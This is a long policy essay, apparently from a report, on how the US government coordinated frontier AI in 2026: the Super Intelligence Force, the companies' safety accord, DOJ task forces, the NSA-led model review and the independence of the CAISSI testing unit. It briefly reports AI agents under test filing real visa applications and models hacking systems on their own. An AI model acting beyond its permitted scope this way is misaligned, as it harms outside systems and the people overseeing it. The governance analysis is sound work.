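Suppose a programme faces ten disputes, one after another, and must settle each before it can continue. The departments take six weeks to agree on each one, while a director takes one week to decide. In total, the departments take 60 weeks and the director takes 10. If the departments are always right, but the director makes two mistakes that each take ten weeks to correct, the director still finishes 30 weeks ahead. Five such mistakes would remove the advantage, and so could a single irreversible mistake.

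Delay can be expensive even without a war, as it was in the helium-3 shortage. But programmes with a single director have to be compared with other urgent programmes, some of which did well with much less central control. OSRD's work on radar and the proximity fuze was as urgent as most of the war effort, but Bush could not tell the armed services what to buy. The EU, which had no single director, started vaccinating less than three weeks after Britain, but then had fewer doses for several months.

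These cases support giving one person the final say when several programmes need the same scarce supplies, or when a dispute is holding up the work. They are weaker evidence for also giving that person control of the research. A programme can also become less urgent before it is finished. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's targets made more sense in 1980 than in 1986, and a faster director would have built more unneeded plants.

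The table includes some of the best-known programmes, so the number of successes in it is weak evidence that the single directors caused them. The table is more useful for comparing what the directors were trying to make and who was going to buy it.

| Programme | Director's powers | Type of goal | Buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear project, 1939–45 | Weak until 1944, then control of research money | A reactor, with a bomb as a distant possibility | The Army at first, then no firm buyer | No working reactor |
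| OSRD, 1941–45 | Research money and contracts, but no control of the armed services | Many weapons and medicines | Mainly the armed services | Radar, the proximity fuze and help with penicillin |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Money, contracts, staff and top priority ratings | One weapon that nobody had built before | The Army | Bombs in under three years |
| Japanese nuclear projects, 1941–45 | No director over both services | A bomb | The Army and Navy separately | No useful enriched uranium |
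| Soviet bomb project, 1945–49 | Almost unlimited, including prison labour | A copy of a proven weapon | The state | A successful test in four years |
| Polaris, 1955–60 | Own budget and contracts | One missile system | The Navy | First patrol three years ahead of the original target |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | Own budget and, from 1963, authority over the field centres | A Moon landing by a fixed date | NASA | Landed on time |
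| US cancer campaign, from 1971 | A larger budget and direct access to the president | Cures for many diseases | Doctors and patients | No general cure, but lower death rates after 1991 |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980–86 | Loan and price guarantees | A daily quantity of fuel | Private fuel buyers | A few per cent of its target at best |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | Control of the research agenda | A new kind of computer | Computer companies and their customers | Working machines with few buyers |
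| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | Advice and logistics, backed by two departments' money and contracts | Vaccines that passed a clear test | The federal government | Two authorised vaccines within a year |

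## Who coordinates frontier AI in the US government now?

Private companies build frontier AI, mostly with their own money, so the US government has no programme like Apollo to direct. Its departments test models, prosecute misuse, buy AI for their own work and try to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Since October 2026 the job of coordinating all this has belonged to a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the third such arrangement in three years.

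### From many agencies to a part-time czar

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, divided the work among dozens of agencies. The Energy Department studied whether AI could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Homeland Security looked at risks to power grids and other critical infrastructure, and Commerce wrote guidelines for testing models. A White House council under the deputy chief of staff kept the agencies to a common timetable. In July 2024 the White House announced that the agencies had finished every task due in the first 270 days. Many of those tasks were reports and guidelines, so the announcement is better evidence that the agencies could follow a shared plan than that AI had become safer.

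The order also used the Defense Production Act to have Commerce make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share their safety test results. Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Trump had already named an AI czar in December 2024, when he chose David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, to advise on AI and cryptocurrency, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Sacks was a part-time "special government employee", a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year, and kept his position at his investment firm. He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which again left most of the work to separate agencies. In 2026 he stepped down and became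 co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts.

### A post and a charter

In September 2026 Trump said he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Congress created the Space Force by law in 2019 as a military branch with its own budget and thousands of staff. Trump started the Super Intelligence Force with a social media post on 4 October, writing that it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. The force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

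According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day term. Counted from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027.

The executive order that Trump signed on 29 September does not mention a task force, although *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, traces the Force to it. The order's full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is about terminology. It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", keeps the existing legal definition for now, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. It also contains a standard clause preserving departments' legal powers, so it would have given Jay Clayton, the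 Force's chairman, no authority over them even if it had created his post.

The Force therefore seems to rest on the post and the charter, which give it no legal power over the departments.

According to CNA, the first meeting divided the work like this:

| Task | Leader | Leader's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the White House Accord, a set of promises by AI companies | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; National Cyber Director |
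| Reporting of incidents and response to them | Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | Co-chair of the science advisers' council |

Michael, Kupor and Ferguson are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government. The Labor Department will receive the Force's findings on jobs. The science advisers' study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

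### Clayton's powers

Of the six powers a director may hold, Clayton has some access to information as chairman of the Force, and little else.

| Power | What the Force has | Who has more |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No known budget | Congress and the departments |
| Priority for supplies | None | The department heads to whom the president has delegated it |
| Contracts | None of its own | The departments, especially Defense |
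| Staff | Senior officials with other full-time jobs | The departments |
| Information | Meetings with companies, and Clayton's access to secret intelligence | The Justice Department and the FTC, which can demand documents |
| Final say | Recommendations to Trump and Wiles | The president |

Clayton's other job, Director of National Intelligence, helps him less than it might, because it gives him some control over the intelligence agencies' budgets but none over Commerce's or Energy's. His committee leaders control more than he does. Michael helps run the Pentagon's research, and Ferguson heads an agency that can sue companies. They bring those powers to the Force as long as they agree with its plans, but Clayton cannot order Ferguson to open a case. He is also unlikely to win an argument with the vice president unless Trump takes his side.

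Clayton's formal authority is much weaker than the authority Roosevelt gave James Byrnes in 1943, because Clayton cannot issue binding directives. Of the four things Ron Klain thought a czar needs, access to the president is the only one Clayton clearly has. He cannot give the job his full attention while he is also responsible for the country's intelligence agencies.

A White House office can still gain influence over an agency's AI work without any formal change. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Other AI work has its own chain of command. One example is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI and government computers for science.

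### Anthropic's visa applications

The Force had its first case before its first official meeting. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. AI agents are models that can take actions on a computer by themselves.

On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) revealed that the White House had responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this the task force's first "action". The task force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

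This may not have been much of a mandate. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV, and Michael had yet to develop the procedure for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Under its charter, the Force is reportedly meant to consider whether the law should require companies to report. On 17 October Clayton was still discussing mandatory reporting as a possibility.

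Companies may obey anyway. Clayton said that officials had "immediately told" Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat, and a company that wants government contracts has good reason to cooperate. But this pressure works best after an incident has become known. If a company's model breaks into a system and nobody outside notices, the company can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet, and the Force has no inspectors to find out. Biden's order did not cover incidents, but a statute backed its requirement that companies report on training and safety tests.

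### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days before announcing the Force, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Six companies signed a safety agreement: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

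According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, the companies committed to setting up strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, creating internal teams for this work, cooperating with independent outside auditors, and forming an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The visa applications show how these layers are supposed to work together. A control should detect that a model under test is filling in real government forms and block it. The internal team should then find out why the model did it. An outside auditor should check that the control works and that the team recorded the incident properly, and the committee should ask whether the company has kept its promises. None of the four commitments gives a government official the power to stop a test or delay a release.

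The Accord had no public timetable for two months. On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls, including ones to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
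| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still called the Accord "nonbinding". The four deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but a company could meet them all with a weak auditor and undemanding standards. The Force's term ends 12 days after the last deadline, so unless Trump extends it, Clayton will have little time to check the results before he has to report.

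Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired in Trump's first term, as a model for AI. Both agencies rely a good deal on dialogue with companies, but they also have legal powers. American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, a separate board inspects the large auditing firms, and the SEC can punish companies that mislead investors. The Federal Reserve can order a bank to change how it operates. An AI company under the Accord hires its own auditor, and model audits have no agreed rules comparable to accounting standards. The first few audits could help develop such rules if the companies publish enough detail.

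The White House has considered making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Trump has rejected calls for more regulation because he thinks it would hold America back in its competition with China.

### The Justice Department reorganises

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. On 13 October, two days before the Force's first meeting, Attorney General Todd Blanche had already signed a memo creating the department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which he announced on 5 November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the new task force as the department's main link to the White House group.

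The memo gives the task force six functions, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps offices from interfering with each other's work, and recommends which offences to concentrate on. It is the main contact for the Force and other agencies. It also takes over an earlier AI task force, coordinates the department's own civil lawsuits, writes guidance for prosecutors, and advises on new laws and rules.

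Blanche designated two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, to co-chair the task force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The remaining members come from the FBI and seven other parts of the department, including its antitrust, criminal and national security divisions.

The Justice Department has divisions in Washington and 93 US attorneys around the country. Each US attorney is responsible for federal prosecutions in one area. Suppose prosecutors in San Francisco and New York both suspect the same company of covering up a hack by one of its models. Without a central record, they might interview the same witnesses, or one office might settle with the company while the other is preparing charges.

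Under the memo, an office should notify the task force, at the task force's request, when it seeks to open an AI investigation and again before it brings charges or agrees to a settlement. ExecutiveGov notes that the process should not slow cases down, and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence.

This gives the task force information but no veto. In some other kinds of case, such as racketeering, federal prosecutors need approval from Washington to bring charges. The AI rule is also looser than a permanent duty to report, because it applies "from time to time" when the task force asks. If the task force rarely asks, it could easily miss an overlap between two offices.

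The arrangement gives Clayton one office to call instead of dozens, and Blanche said it would help the department work with him. But Blanche and his prosecutors still decide whom to charge. Central control over criminal cases probably shouldn't go further than this, because prosecutors have to judge the evidence in each case. A White House official who could direct them might also use that power against a political opponent or a disfavoured company.

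Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created the earlier task force in a memo of 9 January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its main job was to challenge state laws regulating AI, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. The administration argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back innovation, especially at small companies. The new task force took over the earlier one's staff and open matters, so the same body now coordinates prosecutions of AI misuse and lawsuits against states that regulate AI.

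### Turning a promise into a duty

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's system for preventing and reporting misconduct by its own people. Federal prosecutors already consider the quality of these programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek.

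This could give the Accord some legal weight. If a model causes harm and prosecutors find grounds for a case, a company that never hired the auditor it had promised would be in a worse position than one that did. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could do so if a company falsely advertised that an outside auditor had checked its models. Neither route works against a company that simply announces it is leaving the Accord.

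The Commerce Department can act faster through export controls. It can require a single company to get a licence to sell a product abroad by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 it did this to Nvidia for the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. About three months later the government agreed to allow sales again. Export controls can also cover AI models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

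Export controls are poorly suited to making models safer. They can stop a company from selling to foreign customers, but they can't stop a model from breaking into computers during a domestic test. Clayton also does not control them. The commerce secretary does, and he is not one of the Force's four leaders, so Clayton would have to persuade him or ask Trump to.

### Is an intelligence chief the right choice?

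Clayton has clear advantages over Sacks. He has cabinet rank, the Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in July 2026, and he can see secret information about foreign AI programmes and attacks on American companies. He has also been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, so he knows how regulators and prosecutors get information from reluctant companies. The Mint commentary *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called his responsibility for planning against AI threats "a fine starting place" for a government that had not been attentive enough.

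Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times, and spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer. That alone need not matter much, since NASA's James Webb was also a lawyer, and a former budget director. But Webb had thousands of engineers working for him, while Clayton has to rely on experts who work for others. Kupor came from a large venture capital firm and Michael from Uber, so both know technology companies well, although neither is known as an AI researcher. Most of the government's specialists in testing frontier models work at Commerce.

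Expertise in cybersecurity is a more specific problem. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is missing from the Force. CISA is a civilian agency that helps power companies, hospitals and others protect their networks. In 2022 Congress told it to write rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it has spent years on a problem much like Michael's. Kupor, who leads the committee on critical infrastructure, runs the agency that handles federal employment. CISA may still take part, because the Force plans to work with its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. Cairncross also knows the subject from his work as National Cyber Director.

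Putting an intelligence chief in charge of relations with civilian companies raises other problems. A report about a misbehaving chatbot could include users' private conversations, and intelligence agencies work under rules that limit what they may collect about Americans. Foreign customers might also worry about an American AI company that reports regularly to the head of US intelligence. Sending the reports to a civilian agency first would reduce both problems, and CISA would be the obvious candidate. Intelligence officials, who are used to classifying information, might also keep a weakness secret from other AI companies that need to fix it.

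Clayton's two goals may conflict too. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and in September he rejected calls for a pause in AI development. In October he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". A company can often pursue both goals, since customers are unlikely to buy a model that hacks them. But if a safety problem would take months to fix and a Chinese rival were close behind, Clayton would have to choose which goal to put first. One person responsible for both can at least weigh them against each other, which separate agencies might not do, but Trump's instructions to Clayton put American leadership first.

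### The next Congress

The Force had published no findings by early December 2026. Its report to Trump is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, before the report is due. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules after models carried out hacks by themselves during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had earlier objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the Force would produce real protections or only good publicity.

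Congressional committee chairs can summon company executives and demand documents without Trump's agreement. The Truman Committee put similar pressure on Roosevelt before he appointed Byrnes. Passing a law would be harder, because Trump can veto it and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A bill limited to incident reporting might have the best chance, since Clayton has said he is considering a similar requirement.

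## Should the body that tests frontier models answer to the officials who promote them?

Jay Clayton's task force is meant to keep America ahead in AI and to police the companies that build it. To police them, the government has to find out what each new model can do. Under an executive order of June 2026, the security agencies test how well models can attack computers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, tests for a wider range of dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons. During 2026 the White House increased its control over both the security agencies and CAISI.

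### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The three agencies had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and Commerce.

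The review works like this:

1. A company asks whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies have a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
2. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
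3. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. The company releases the model to those partners, and later to everyone else.

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It also rules out using this section of the order to require a licence or approval for new models.

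### Where the review can stall

The order limits how long the government may have access to a model, but sets no deadline for the decisions before and after that access. Suppose a company wants its partners to have a model on 1 October and the public to have it on 1 November. On 15 August it asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA director takes three weeks to decide. The agencies then use their full 30 days of access, which end on 5 October. Choosing the partners takes another two weeks. The partners get the model on 19 October and have 13 days to fix their systems instead of 31, unless the company delays the public release.

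Doing some of these steps at the same time would help. But if the Treasury wants a bank on the list of partners and CISA wants a water company, the order names nobody to settle the disagreement. It names a single decision-maker only for whether a model is covered.

Even if the tests find something alarming, the company may still release the model, because the review is voluntary. An official who wants to stop the release has to use some other power. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company's frontier models were offline for nineteen days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Commerce formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to Trump. The government's testers had examined the model days earlier, but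 their findings seem to have made little difference.

OpenAI then had to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to approved users for two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argued that companies were going along with an informal process because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the review is less voluntary than it sounds in the order.

### A secret standard

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. The tests and the threshold are classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models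 remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it in an interview.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA worries about. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

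That doesn't explain why the timetable and the rules for choosing partners have to be secret. De Mooy points out that the government has long published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. In August, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) similarly asked the administration for an unclassified account of its standards for limiting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary.

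The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

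### CAISSI's year

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff is small but includes some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements.

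The unit receives $10 million a year from Congress. A loan from a government technology fund raised its funding to about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISSI, and the White House removed him four days later. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director as well, and CAISSI still had no permanent director in November.

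In May the unit announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. After Trump signed the June order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told the unit to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried the order out. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work the unit was already doing.

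The halt was less complete than many accounts suggest. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's news page lists several later publications. These include assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and a joint study with Britain's testers. The study found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST also published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

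All three models assessed after the halt are Chinese. In 2024, the unit and its British counterpart had published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's own AI plan required the unit to study both. An American company choosing a model can therefore read its government's findings on Chinese models but very little on recent American ones.

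### From Commerce to the White House

On 12 October CNA relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department and wanted the unit's leaders closer to where the administration made AI decisions. A Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the unit.

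The administration has a point, because the unit's tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos, and testing doesn't make anyone safer if nobody consults the testers. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the unit more attention, and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

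Political pressure could also make tests too harsh. A White House feuding with a company might want that company's model to look dangerous, and after what happened to Burns, a director might hesitate to disagree. Independence therefore protects the companies as well as the public, which may be one reason OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI.

But Commerce was never neutral, so moving the staff would take them from one group of officials who promote AI to another. The department's main purpose is to help American business grow, and CAISSI's mission, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. In a March presentation by NIST (2026), two of the unit's five focus areas were about getting more people to use AI, at home and abroad.

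The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) suggested in June that the NSA and CAISI should work together, with CAISI publishing as much as possible. That arrangement makes sense, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and a civilian unit can talk more freely to outside researchers.

### Testers in Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract data centres and spread AI through public services. In February 2025 the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in government, on the same day it gave the institute its present name. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has no stronger formal protection for its independence than CAISI has.

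The British institute has still done more in public than the American unit. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American unit. Money explains part of the difference. The Associated Press and Transformer compare the two budgets differently, but both put the British one at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, and the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American unit. British ministers have also let the institute keep publishing, but no law gives it that right, so they could change their minds.

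The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Yet the same office has units that support European AI research and help companies adopt the technology.

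| Tester | Parent body | Money | Powers over companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review | Defense Department, with the Treasury and CISA | The agencies' own budgets | None under the order | No duty to publish |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None | Mainly assessments of Chinese models since June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | About $80–90 million a year | None | Regular research, including findings on named models |
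| EU AI Office | European Commission | About €46.5 million to set it up | Evaluation, restriction and fines | No general duty to publish evaluations |

None of the four is fully separate from officials who promote AI. The British institute has no legal powers but has a good record of finding and publishing weaknesses. The European office has had its powers for only a few months. The American nuclear industry has a much longer record.

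### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a new type of reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own advisory committee of safety experts reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction anyway and refused to publish the report.

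A commissioner who disagreed told Congress about it. In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on power reactors. Fermi 1 partly melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked coolant. Very little radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. The accident therefore did not settle whether the site was too dangerous, but the public had been entitled to know that the experts had doubts.

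The conflict also affected research. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated reactor core. The commission's regulators wanted more experiments, but a division that developed reactors controlled the money, and its director, Milton Shaw, preferred to spend it on a future kind of reactor. The regulators therefore depended on the promoters for their evidence, even though they had legal power over every plant. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own scientists said they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

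Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over development. The regulator inherited most of its staff from the old commission, along with many of their habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. The inquiry also thought five commissioners were too many to run the agency and recommended a single administrator, a change that did not require putting regulation back under the promoters. President Carter kept the five but strengthened the chairman.

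Critics have since complained of the opposite problem, that a regulator has a reason to be too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. An AI tester that could block releases might develop the same bias, but the risk is smaller for a body like CAISI, which can only report what it finds.

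### Why Naval Reactors was different

The strongest argument against separation is the record of Naval Reactors, the office that supplied power plants for the Polaris submarines. Hyman Rickover ran it from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time, and was responsible for designing the reactors, buying them, training their crews and keeping them safe. His successors have kept the same combination of duties. By the office's own account, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident, a record that no civilian programme of that size has beaten.

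Rickover's organisation had several advantages that are hard to copy:

- The director could not pass the blame to anyone else. If a reactor failed, the same person had approved the design, the builder and the crew's training.
- Directors stay for a long time. Since Rickover retired, the term has been eight years, long enough to have to live with the results of a bad decision.
- The office mostly built one type of reactor for one customer, and tried new designs on land before sending them to sea.
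- Its inspectors at shipyards and laboratories reported straight to headquarters, so local managers could not suppress their findings.
- Outside nuclear safety experts reviewed its designs, although they could not refuse a licence.

So even Rickover had a second opinion, and he controlled only the reactor. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and caused an electrical fault that shut the reactor down. The crew could not restart it quickly enough to drive the submarine to the surface. Rickover's office later shortened the restart procedure. For the rest of the submarine, the Navy set up a safety programme that separated the managers responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers who certified the work. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that programme.

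Milton Shaw, who held back the money for cooling research, had learned to manage under Rickover, whose strict central control had worked well for submarines. But in civilian nuclear power, private companies were building many large plants, and Shaw was trying to develop a new kind of reactor while funding safety research on the existing ones.

Coordinating frontier AI is more like Shaw's job than Rickover's. Private companies build the models, release new ones every few months and sell them to millions of people. Clayton, Kratsios and Cairncross do not design the models or train the people who use them. They might get credit if America leads and blame the company if something goes wrong, which is nearly the reverse of Rickover's position.

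### One tester without one boss

A government can have a central tester without putting it under the director who promotes the technology. With one main tester, scarce experts don't repeat the same work in several departments, companies share their secrets with fewer people, and all companies face the same tests. None of these benefits depends on the director being able to dismiss the tester or rewrite its reports.

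A director does need the results quickly, and the tester needs to be present when officials discuss them. Leung's two jobs in Britain suggest that a tester can have this access while its institute continues to publish. The director or the president can still decide to accept a risk that the tester has found. But if the tester reports only to the director, nobody else can tell whether the director overruled a serious warning or never received one. In the screening model, this would let the first screener edit the second screener's opinion.

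The FDA's handling of the Covid vaccines is a useful precedent. The agency was part of a department that was helping to run Operation Warp Speed, but it still held companies to a standard it had made public. CAISSI could do something similar for the less sensitive risks by publishing its methods in advance and a summary of each result afterwards, while the NSA kept the details of cyberattacks secret.

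Some members of Congress want to establish CAISSI in law. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would define its duties, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. Lawmakers have also discussed moving the unit to another department, such as Energy, whose laboratories already work with secrets. Two directors left within about three months, so a fixed term for the director would probably help more than moving the unit.

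A law alone would not be enough. Congress requires the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to publish its annual reports online. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74% of its staff, and in 2026 the office put its reports behind a login for people with a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A Pentagon official said the restriction was needed because foreign enemies might use AI to search the reports for weaknesses in American weapons.

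## Who decides where computing power goes?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips, together with the data centres and electricity they need, are known as compute. A government that decided who got compute would have far more influence over frontier AI than one that only tested finished models. In the United States, companies make most of these decisions.

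### Who owns the chips

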